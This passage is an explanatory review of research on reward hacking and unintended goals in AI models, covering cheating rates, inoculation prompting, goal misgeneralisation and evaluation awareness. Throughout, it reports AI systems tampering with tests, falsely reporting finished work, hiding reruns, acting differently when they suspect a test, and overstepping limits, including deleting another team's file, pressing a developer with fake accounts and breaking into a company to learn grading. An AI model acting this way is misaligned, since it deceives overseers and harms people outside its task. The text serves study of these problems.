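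Tan and colleagues also tested the method on Taylor and colleagues' harmless cheats. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced broad misalignment, although the model still learned to cheat. The instruction has to describe the trait. In their experiments with insecure code, an irrelevant instruction didn't help, and neither did one that closely resembled a successful instruction but didn't mention the code's flaws. Even after training with a successful instruction, a later prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment.

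In Jose and Stastny's replication, inoculated models learned to cheat but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that an earlier replication by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation. The method evidently doesn't work on every model or in every setting.

Khalifa and colleagues compared it with other remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, after fine-tuning the model on o4-mini's solutions. Every remedy kept the rate of cheating below 20%, but their effects on honest work were very different.

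| Remedy | Puzzles the model really solved |
|---|---|
| Strict warning not to edit the tests | Fell to zero |
| Milder warning | Levelled off near 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early in training, then partly recovered |
| Lower reward for cheating | Kept improving |
| Removing the cheats from the fine-tuning examples | Rose to about 78% |

Giving cheats a lower reward discourages cheating only when the model already solves the problem honestly fairly often, a weakness that would matter more on harder problems. Suppose a real solution earns 1, a cheat earns 0.5 and a failure earns 0. If a group of eight attempts contains four solutions and four cheats, the mean reward is 0.75, and GRPO gives the cheats a weight of −1. If it contains two solutions, two cheats and four failures, the mean is 0.375, so the cheats get a positive weight of about +0.3.

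An instruction protects a model only if the developer can insert it into the training. Jose and Stastny therefore tested whether they could protect a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find loopholes. The model's answers matched this view in every direct test. They described reward hacking favorably, kept to that position in debate, and approved of the model's own cheating.

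Reinforcement learning on the faulty problems then made the models trained on the documents more misaligned than the models that had never seen them. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them between 0.25 and 0.36. This is the most extreme of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so p = 1/126, or about 0.008. Inoculation prompting still worked after the document training, although one version of the instruction became unreliable.

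The researchers think the documents failed because they had to overcome a link between cheating and bad character that the model already had, presumably from pretraining. In a second experiment, documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model lacked. After the same reinforcement learning, the model did give more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Hu, Wright and colleagues had already found, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, that documents which merely discuss reward hacking can make it more or less common. The failure of the first documents may not extend to much larger sets or to other models, but it shows that a model's stated opinion of a habit can be a poor guide to what the habit will lead to.

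### Whether honest problems teach cheating

Taylor and colleagues supplied the cheats as examples, and Jose and Stastny described them in the prompt and rewarded only cheating. Such experiments show what may happen once a model has learned to cheat, but not how often models learn to cheat in ordinary training.

*Countdown-Code* comes closer, because an honest solution also earned the full reward. Only two of the eight models began to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. When the researchers removed o4-mini's cheats from the fine-tuning examples, Qwen2.5-7B hardly ever cheated when put through the same reinforcement learning, even with the loophole still open. The selection view predicts this, since training can reward a cheat only if the model sometimes tries it. The result is less reassuring for stronger models, which are more likely to think of a cheat, as o4-mini did without any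 examples from the researchers.

When a program grades ordinary mathematics problems by comparing the final answer with a key that the model can't edit, training can't directly teach the model to rewrite tests. It can still reward guessing and bluffing. A model that has learned to guess may or may not also be more likely to tamper with tests, and Khalifa and colleagues note that naturally occurring reward hacking in mathematical training remains unstudied.

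Thaman's benchmark offers some indirect evidence on whether shortcuts spread. It gives agents realistic multi-step tasks, such as searching logs or training a small model, that can be done honestly but also allow shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems directly after pretraining. In one run, R1-Zero read the code that would check its submission, saw that the code never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

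Both models started from the same base, but DeepSeek-V3 was also trained on example answers that showed how an assistant should behave. That training may have reduced its cheating, in which case reinforcement learning may not have increased R1-Zero's. Testing the base model would help distinguish the two explanations, though it may be too weak an agent to complete the tasks.

Cheating also depends on opportunity. Simple changes, such as putting the grader's files out of reach, cut cheating by 87.7% in Thaman's tests without lowering the success rate.

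Honest training can weaken good conduct in other ways. *Self-Jailbreaking* found that harmless training on mathematics or code made some models less likely to refuse harmful requests, although a little safety data prevented this.

### How often current models cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, is the widest comparison of current models. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

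OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Developers throughout the industry use reinforcement learning, yet these cheating rates differ by a factor of almost 80, so such training doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. The rates don't show why some models cheat so little. Those models may never have learned to cheat, or later training may have suppressed the habit. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean about 8,000 cheats in a million similar runs.

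A low cheating rate on one set of tasks may not hold on another. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from tests of hacking ability. All five frontier models tested cheated without being prompted to, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI treats its counts as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

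Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that people commonly read Gray Swan's figures as showing that minor cheating is a sign of worse behavior when more is at stake. The training experiments give that reading some support, but a ranking can't establish it, especially since Jagadeesh and colleagues found that even two tests of reward hacking were not strongly correlated.

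### Cheating that spreads without training

Cheating can also carry over to new tasks without any change to a model's weights. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could report the fault instead. When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

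Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect depended on the conversation itself. But in networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, none of the 3,055 agents tested on the second problem cheated.

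One explanation is that agents took an accepted cheat as permission to cheat, and many of them gave this as their reason. Another is that the record showed them code that passed. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

These habits last only as long as the conversation, unless a developer trains a model on the results. A company that trains its next model on its agents' accepted work would include the accepted cheats too, much as Khalifa and colleagues collected accepted cheats from o4-mini.

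## When a trained habit amounts to an unintended goal

An agent that keeps rewriting code until the tests pass will score well in training, whatever causes this behaviour. It might be repeating a learned response to error messages. It might want the tests to pass or want a high score, or it might want something unrelated to the code and do well in training because that helps it get what it wants later. Under Soares's behaviourist definition, a mere learned response doesn't count as wanting, because it would fail at an unfamiliar obstacle, but the definition doesn't separate the other explanations. To tell those apart, researchers have to change the situation and see what the agent does.

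### Four explanations for the same persistence

| Explanation | Change in the situation | What the agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| A reflex set off by context | The user asks only for a summary of a log that mentions a failed test | Start editing the code anyway |
| A goal limited to the current task | Something blocks the usual fix, and later the user cancels the task | Find another way to make the tests pass, then stop at the cancellation |
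| A wish for reward or approval | The agent learns that a reviewer's rating will decide its score and the tests won't count | Neglect the tests and work on impressing the reviewer |
| A standing goal across tasks | Several unrelated tasks offer a chance of the same outcome, such as lasting access to a company's servers | Take the chance each time, even at some cost to the task |

A standing goal could even be about the tests. An agent with that goal would use its access to go back and repair the old project a week later, while writing a report for someone else.

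Some of these signs are ambiguous. An agent may impress the reviewer because it has concluded that the user wants this. Developers could test for reward-seeking more directly by offering a high reward for something the user clearly doesn't want, such as breaking a working program, and then giving that reward. An agent that cares only about the task should refuse. Standing goals are the hardest to detect, because an agent that understood its situation would have a reason to behave well whenever an opportunity to pursue them might be a test.

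### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example of an unintended goal comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play it, rewarding the agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. This was goal misgeneralisation, because the agent still played competently but did not pursue the coin.

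The reward was correct, since only the coin earned it, but the training levels gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level. Similarly, passing the tests can amount to writing working code when the tests are thorough, but on a project with poor tests, an agent can pass them with code that doesn't work.

However, a habit of moving right would explain much of what the CoinRun agent did. To show that an agent is steering towards a target, researchers need a setting where reaching that target requires different movements each time.

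### Preferences in a maze

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used 8-by-8 mazes. Each attempt took place in a new maze, with the agent and the goal in random squares. The agent saw an image of the maze and had up to 200 steps. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. The goal was an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes, such as a red cross.

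They trained 12 agents, one for each possible goal. They then trained copies of each on a second goal, which was always red or black. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108. Each stage lasted three million steps.

Next, they put two objects in each maze, a choice these agents had never faced. They used every pair from a set of 24 objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes. Each agent made 100 attempts at each of the 276 resulting test environments.

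The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, similar to a chess rating, with a higher score meaning that the agent was more likely to choose that object over another. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers a larger group of 298 agents, some of which had trained in mazes that also contained a worthless object.

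For most practical purposes, it is enough that describing an agent as having a goal predicts what it will do, whether or not the agent "really" has one. Brown and Young could predict choices they hadn't yet looked at from their 24 scores. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Someone could indeed describe any behaviour as the pursuit of a goal, if only the goal of doing exactly what the agent did, but that description wouldn't predict anything.

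The reward did not determine which goal an agent learned. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses of any colour to other red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Shape usually mattered more than colour, probably because networks of this type learn shapes more readily.

Goals learned in the first stage also persisted through the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage.

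### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from nothing but the list of goals it had trained on. Their method, latent policy gradients, gives each object *x* a value *v*(*x*), which is the sum of a value for its colour and one for its shape. In a maze with objects *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the agent reaches *a* is

P(*a*) = e^*v*(*a*) / (e^*v*(*a*) + e^*v*(*b*) + 1)

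where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Training on a goal *g* raises its value until it reaches a ceiling, 1/τ. The number τ allows for agents that pursue their goals imperfectly. The values of other objects change according to their similarity to the goal, *K*. If training runs until the values settle, then

new *v*(*x*) = old *v*(*x*) + (1/τ − old *v*(*g*)) × *K*(*x*, *g*) / *K*(*g*, *g*)

The similarities describe how the network treats the objects, and Brown and Young estimated them from the agents' choices. A blue diamond's similarity to itself is 8.84, a red cross's similarity to itself is 12.57, and the similarity between the two is −1.04. The estimates imply a ceiling of 1.43 on an object's value. Suppose both objects start with a value of zero. Training on blue diamonds raises their value to 1.43 and changes the value of red crosses by 1.43 × (−1.04 / 8.84) ≈ −0.17. Training on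 red crosses then raises their value by 1.60, to the ceiling, and changes the value of blue diamonds by 1.60 × (−1.04 / 12.57) ≈ −0.13.

| Training | Value of blue diamond | Value of red cross | Chance of reaching blue diamond | Chance of reaching red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue diamonds, then red crosses | 1.30 | 1.43 | 41% | 47% |
| Red crosses only | −0.12 | 1.43 | 15% | 69% |

The old goal survives because the second-stage mazes contain no blue diamonds. An agent that would still seek them loses no reward, so training does little to remove the preference.

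The formula also shows how an old goal can prevent a new one from forming. If an agent first trains on red diamonds, it already values red crosses at 0.60 before encountering one, because they are also red, and only 0.83 remains to be gained. The value of the cross shape ends up at 0.36, compared with 0.97 for an agent trained on red crosses alone. Brown and Young saw the same effect in their agents. If language models behave similarly, a model that already had the goal of passing tests would learn little from later practice at writing good code, as long as passing the tests still earned most of the reward.

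The full method uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs, or 79.0% after leaving out attempts that reached neither object. A version that used only the most recent goal scored 77.3% and 71.7%. A version that used all the goals but ignored their order did almost as well as the full method, so which goals an agent had trained on mattered much more than their order. These figures come from the data used for fitting, but the method also worked on agents left out of the fitting. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its error on agents with two stages was about half the error from assuming every outcome was equally likely.

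The maze agents differ greatly from language models. Their networks had 4.8 million weights, started from random values and were trained only on mazes, whereas a language model has already learned from text about many goals before reinforcement learning begins. Brown and Young tested one kind of network and one training algorithm, with a single run for each agent. The objects in their mazes also divide neatly into colour and shape, and it is unclear what the equivalent parts of a goal like "the code works" would be. The experiment shows that a goal can outlast the training that produced it, and that this can follow a simple rule. It does not estimate how often that happens in models trained on mathematics and code.

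### Which motives training would favour

Researchers can't list every situation a language model might meet, but they can ask which motives its training would strengthen. In the behavioral selection model, an approach set out in December 2025, motives gain or lose influence over a language model's actions. A motive gains influence if training rewards the actions it leads to.

Suppose a coding task has ten tests, one of which is wrong, and the reward is the number that pass. An agent that wants to write correct code will pass nine. An agent that wants the tests to pass, or one that wants reward, will add a special case for the faulty test and pass all ten. An agent with a standing goal, such as acquiring computing power, will do the same if it realises that a low score might lead training to change its goal. Training therefore works against the agent that wants to write correct code and can't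 distinguish between the other three. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, emphasises that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once the model is in use.

An agent could also score ten with a patchwork of narrow motives, such as reflexes or task-limited goals, each tied to one kind of situation. A patchwork works well if developers use only a few kinds of grader, and it takes less reasoning than working out each time what the grader would reward. But it fails on new kinds of problem, where a general desire for reward still works. More varied training should therefore favour general motives more strongly.

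There are also far more possible standing goals than ways of wanting reward. But an agent with a standing goal has to work out each time why scoring well serves that goal, and it may misjudge when it is safe to act. We don't know how much weight each argument deserves. Training also doesn't push behaviour all the way to the highest reward, because models never try some of the tricks that would earn it. So a motive that pretraining made common may end up in the trained model even if another would have scored slightly better.

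Testing also selects among models. If developers honestly offer a reward for bad behaviour, an agent that wants reward will accept and expose itself. An agent with a lasting goal may decline, because it needs the developers to keep using it. Discarding every model that fails such tests could therefore remove the reward-seekers and leave the agents with lasting goals, which are more dangerous.

The approach leaves out what happens when a model reflects on its own motives and revises them, an important gap that the follow-up acknowledges. It also works poorly if each change in training depends heavily on the ones before it, and the persistence of old goals in the mazes suggests that this might be the case.

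### Whether current models have standing goals

In the worst recent incidents, models mostly seem to have been pursuing a task or a score. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

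Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and other incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". The last describes a task-limited goal, which can be dangerous even if it ends with the task.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. This may be an example of reward-seeking, but an agent that cared only about its task might do the same if the grading details helped it find the answer. To distinguish these motives, researchers could tell an agent that its answer is right but that a faulty grader will mark it wrong. An agent that wants a high score should then change its answer.

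*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that largely wants to help but does sloppy safety work because of its "drive to score well", and calls this somewhat similar to the current situation. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* observes that current AIs generally don't try to influence the world beyond the task in front of them, for example by using unrelated conversations to steer money to causes they favour. A standing goal would produce attempts of that kind.

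A more direct question is whether reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to seek things that would serve almost any goal, such as resources or their own survival. He et al. (2025) compared o1 and similar reasoning models with models trained mainly on human feedback. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. This is a worrying way to carry out the task, but the money-making goal came from the prompt. As with the o1 incident, only a test of the same model before and after reinforcement learning could show that the training was responsible. To show that the model had begun to pursue resources for their own sake, the test would have to use tasks where extra resources were of no use.

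Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the most detailed public case that the company's models lack dangerous hidden goals. It argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely". A harmful standing goal would presumably count as such misalignment. The report bases this conclusion on four arguments, about earlier models, models deliberately trained to be misaligned, the training methods used, and tests of the current models. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they don't all share the same weakness.

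Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

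METR's agreement is therefore little evidence about what goals the models have. A model with a harmful standing goal but no means of achieving it would also pose a low risk, until a more capable model inherited the goal. The review was also fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though METR states that nothing was redacted and that none of its conclusions changed.

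### Models that suspect a test

Most of this evidence comes from tests, and a test loses much of its value if the model recognises it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a harmful standing goal. A model without such a goal passes a certain test 95% of the time. A model with the goal passes only 20% of the time if it believes the situation is real, but always passes if it realises it is being tested. A pass lowers the chance of a harmful goal from 5% to about 1% if models never recognise the test, but leaves it at about 5% if they always do, in which case repeating the test doesn't help.

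A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. For example, it may attack a network it believes is simulated because it thinks nobody will be harmed. So suspicion could bias test results in either direction.

In Anthropic's own audits, Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to act on such suspicions often. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), one model used tools that read the tested model's internal activity, and another scored the results from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tested model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour. The overall rate may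 also hide the cases that matter most, because if a model recognises mainly the tests that would tempt it to misbehave, its conduct in the other 57% offers little reassurance.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added one line explaining that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

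The result, which peralice describes as very tentative, has at least three possible explanations. Fable 5.2 may want approval and behave better when it thinks someone is judging it. It may have read the line as a hint that the shortcut was forbidden and simply followed the user's wishes. Or it may be hiding a standing goal, though the experiment doesn't suggest a particular one. Despite its low cheating rate on obvious traps, the model was dishonest elsewhere. In some runs, it misreported the numbers its own code used, and it exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming benchmark.

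This problem already affects how experts interpret progress. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 after the hacking incident, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have become better at noticing when someone was evaluating them.

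## Whether good conduct carries to tasks no one can check

Companies want AI to do some tasks, such as judging whether a new model is safe, where people can't reliably tell a good answer from a bad one that looks good. Developers can't simply reward good answers on these tasks, but they can train a model to be honest and careful where they can check its work, and hope that it behaves the same way elsewhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that training a model on health conversations made it less likely to cheat at programming. This gives the hope some support, but graders could assess both kinds of task.

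### Judging the steps instead of the answer

Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to Do Alignment Research We Don't Already Know How to Do* (2025) addresses a worry about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. If the people training a model don't know how to do this research, the model may only learn to repeat their mistakes more fluently. Clymer proposes training the model to improve its beliefs as well as the best human experts can, and to report its findings as faithfully as they would. The trainers have to recognise a good step towards the right answer, but they don't need to know the answer in advance. For example, someone who doesn't know whether a safety technique works can still see that a model has run the experiment most likely to expose a flaw in the technique.

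The proposal fails if graders mistake a persuasive step for a good one, or if the model takes good steps only when it predicts that someone will grade them.

In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith (2025) also recommends looking beyond the finished work. When people can't judge a piece of research directly, they have to rely more on what they know about the system that produced it. For example, a detective may believe a suspect's alibi partly because few people could invent such a detailed and consistent story. The same story would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence, which could invent one more easily.

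If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, Carlsmith suggests training a model on level 1 and testing it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it would also do well on level 3. This assumes that the jump from level 2 to level 3 resembles the jump from level 1 to level 2, which isn't guaranteed. Kordi and colleagues found that gains shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and Pang and Wang's model stopped using a good method on longer problems. Models trained to grade easy problems have carried over to hard ones better than models trained to solve them, but the researchers who found this had an answer key for the hard problems too.

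A later Carlsmith essay applies similar reasoning to conduct. Nobody can safely test whether a powerful model would refuse a real chance to seize control. But researchers can test its behaviour in a huge number of situations where a failure would do little harm, see how different kinds of training change it, and build a theory that predicts its behaviour elsewhere. For this to work, three conditions have to hold:

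- Researchers can tell accurately whether the model is following instructions in the safe situations, and can get it to do so.
- The model isn't faking good behaviour to mislead them about what it will do later.
- They understand generalisation well enough to foresee other ways in which its behaviour might change in the dangerous situations.

The instructions must also forbid the dangerous acts, which Carlsmith thinks is comparatively easy. The first condition is already difficult to meet, because graders who reward cheating they fail to notice may give the model bad motives. Carlsmith adds that a model rewarded for cheating won't necessarily attempt a takeover, and that nobody yet knows which flaws in training lead to which dangerous behaviour. The second condition seems hardest to him, because a model good enough at faking would behave just like a trustworthy one.

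He is more hopeful about research that experiments or mathematics can test than about research that people can assess only by thinking it through. He therefore suggests automating the testable kind first and using it to develop better ways of grading the rest.

### What a flawed grader rewards

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this plan could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one. Both conditions matter, since people can reliably recognise a bus in a photograph without precise criteria.

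One of their reasons is that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a model writes research reports that a grader passes or fails. Some reports are sound, some contain a visible mistake, and some omit failed experiments. The grader passes 10% of the reports with visible mistakes. It can't see what a report leaves out, so it passes 90% of those that omit failed experiments. It passes only 70% of the sound reports, which look less impressive because they include the failures. In each round, the developer trains the model to write the three kinds of report in the same proportions as among those that passed. With these invented numbers, the shares change as follows.

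| | Before training | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reports | 40% | 56% | 36% |
| Reports with a visible mistake | 40% | 8% | 0% |
| Reports that hide failed experiments | 20% | 36% | 64% |
| Reports the grader passes | 50% | 72% | 83% |

The first round helps because it mostly removes reports with visible mistakes. After that, the pass rate keeps rising while the share of sound reports falls. Even if the grader passed sound reports and reports that hide failures equally often, removing those with visible mistakes would raise the share that hide failures from a fifth to a third.

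Reviewers may also miss errors that no human colleague would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for hidden plotting and saves it as "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Renaming the file is trivial, but a reviewer might not think to look for the problem.

Their third concern is that AI errors may be correlated, because copies of a model share weights and training data. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a false assumption that makes them wrong, that chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues suggest the persona selection model as one assumption that ten such studies might share. Human researchers share assumptions too,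 but they differ from one another more than copies of a model do.

The first of these objections applies most directly to training on flawed judgements of research. Clymer and Carlsmith could reply that developers should give rewards only where graders are reliable. Bowkis and colleagues answer that developers would then have no direct way to measure whether good performance had carried over. For example, a developer who wants a model to design experiments that reveal dishonesty might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty badly, the model may learn only to predict their results. The fact that models already write well is weak evidence that good performance carries over, because people are fairly good judges of writing and developers could have trained that skill directly.

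This is a strong argument against assuming that good conduct will carry over, but it doesn't show that good conduct won't. How often models produce convincing but faulty work has to be measured.

### Work that looks finished

The most detailed account of how current models handle such work is Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026. Greenblatt found that models often oversold their results, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks, tasks outside ordinary software engineering, and tasks that a program couldn't easily check.

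In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could handle several operations at once and be interrupted. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they tested the old code. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

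Other cases were similar. A model built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but each one gave away the result of an intermediate step. The model showed Greenblatt a neat sample without comment, then identified the flaw as soon as he asked whether there were any issues. Another model ran a script to set up new computers, got error messages indicating that the script had failed, and reported that the task was done. When Opus 4.5 had to reproduce a published study, it often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report.

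The quick admissions suggest that the models could recognise the problems, but they don't show that the models were aware of them while working, because a direct question may prompt a model to re-examine what it did.

Greenblatt mainly blames the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. If graders penalise a visible failure more than a quiet omission, a model gets more reward by skipping the part most likely to fail. He thinks this produces a mixture of habits that make work look successful, rather than a coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage. Some of the early stopping may have the simpler cause that running over the length limit reduced the model's reward in training, since Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of room for more text.

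Having a second AI review the work only partly solves the problem. Reviewers sometimes believed misleading write-ups, and runs that cheated could look better to them than runs that achieved more. Greenblatt estimates that the prompts and checks he designed for his own tasks removed about 80% of one aspect of the problem and 50% of another.

His account rests mostly on his own work with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which he often left running for long periods on unusually hard projects. He reports no systematic counts and acknowledges that lack of ability could explain some of the failures. He gave a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about the result.

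How hard a task is may matter as much as whether anyone can check it. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. A program can check code, so these failures can't all come from tasks that nobody can grade. Greenblatt's hardest tasks were often also the hardest to check, so his examples don't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of poor checking.

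### Persistence without a failure signal

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

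In an earlier round of the test, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A crash would have alerted the agent to a problem, but nothing identified this mistake, so the agent had to suspect its own setup to catch it.

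Agents behaved differently when they had a score to raise. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. When they struggled, both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

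These results suggest that persistence learned on checkable tasks may depend on a signal that the agent has failed, and a research plan that merely looks adequate doesn't give one.

But the evidence is indirect, because the tests used different tasks and mostly different models. Agents that had a score didn't always persist, either. In Owen and Bye's test, Fable 5.1 started implementing a successful published method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Poor judgement could also explain why models settle for a first attempt. A model that thinks its draft is better than an expert's has no reason to revise it, however persistent it is.

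To separate these explanations, researchers could train one copy of a model that can already use tools by RLVR on mathematics and code, and leave another copy unchanged. Both copies would attempt research tasks whose results the researchers know but the models don't, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest using projects completed after a model's training data ends. In one condition, a program would check whether each draft met the required standard and report the result to the copy. In the other, the copy would have the same instructions and token limit but would decide for itself when to stop. Experts who didn't know which copy had written each draft would grade the first and last drafts.

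If RLVR teaches general persistence, the trained copy should test and revise its work more than the other copy in both conditions. If it teaches the model to respond to failure, the difference should appear mainly when the program gives a verdict. The researchers could also show each copy its own draft beside a better one, without saying who wrote them. A copy that reliably picks the better draft but still submits its first attempt probably lacks persistence. A copy that prefers its own draft may lack judgement.

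A third copy could test whether honesty carries over. The researchers would train it on the same mathematics and programming problems, but would also reward it for accurately reporting faults they had planted in its work. They would then count the faults that each copy left out of its research reports. They could repeat the count on tasks that are progressively harder for non-experts to grade, but whose answers experts still know. If the third copy's advantage shrinks steadily as the tasks get harder to grade, developers should not expect much of it to remain on tasks that even experts can't grade.
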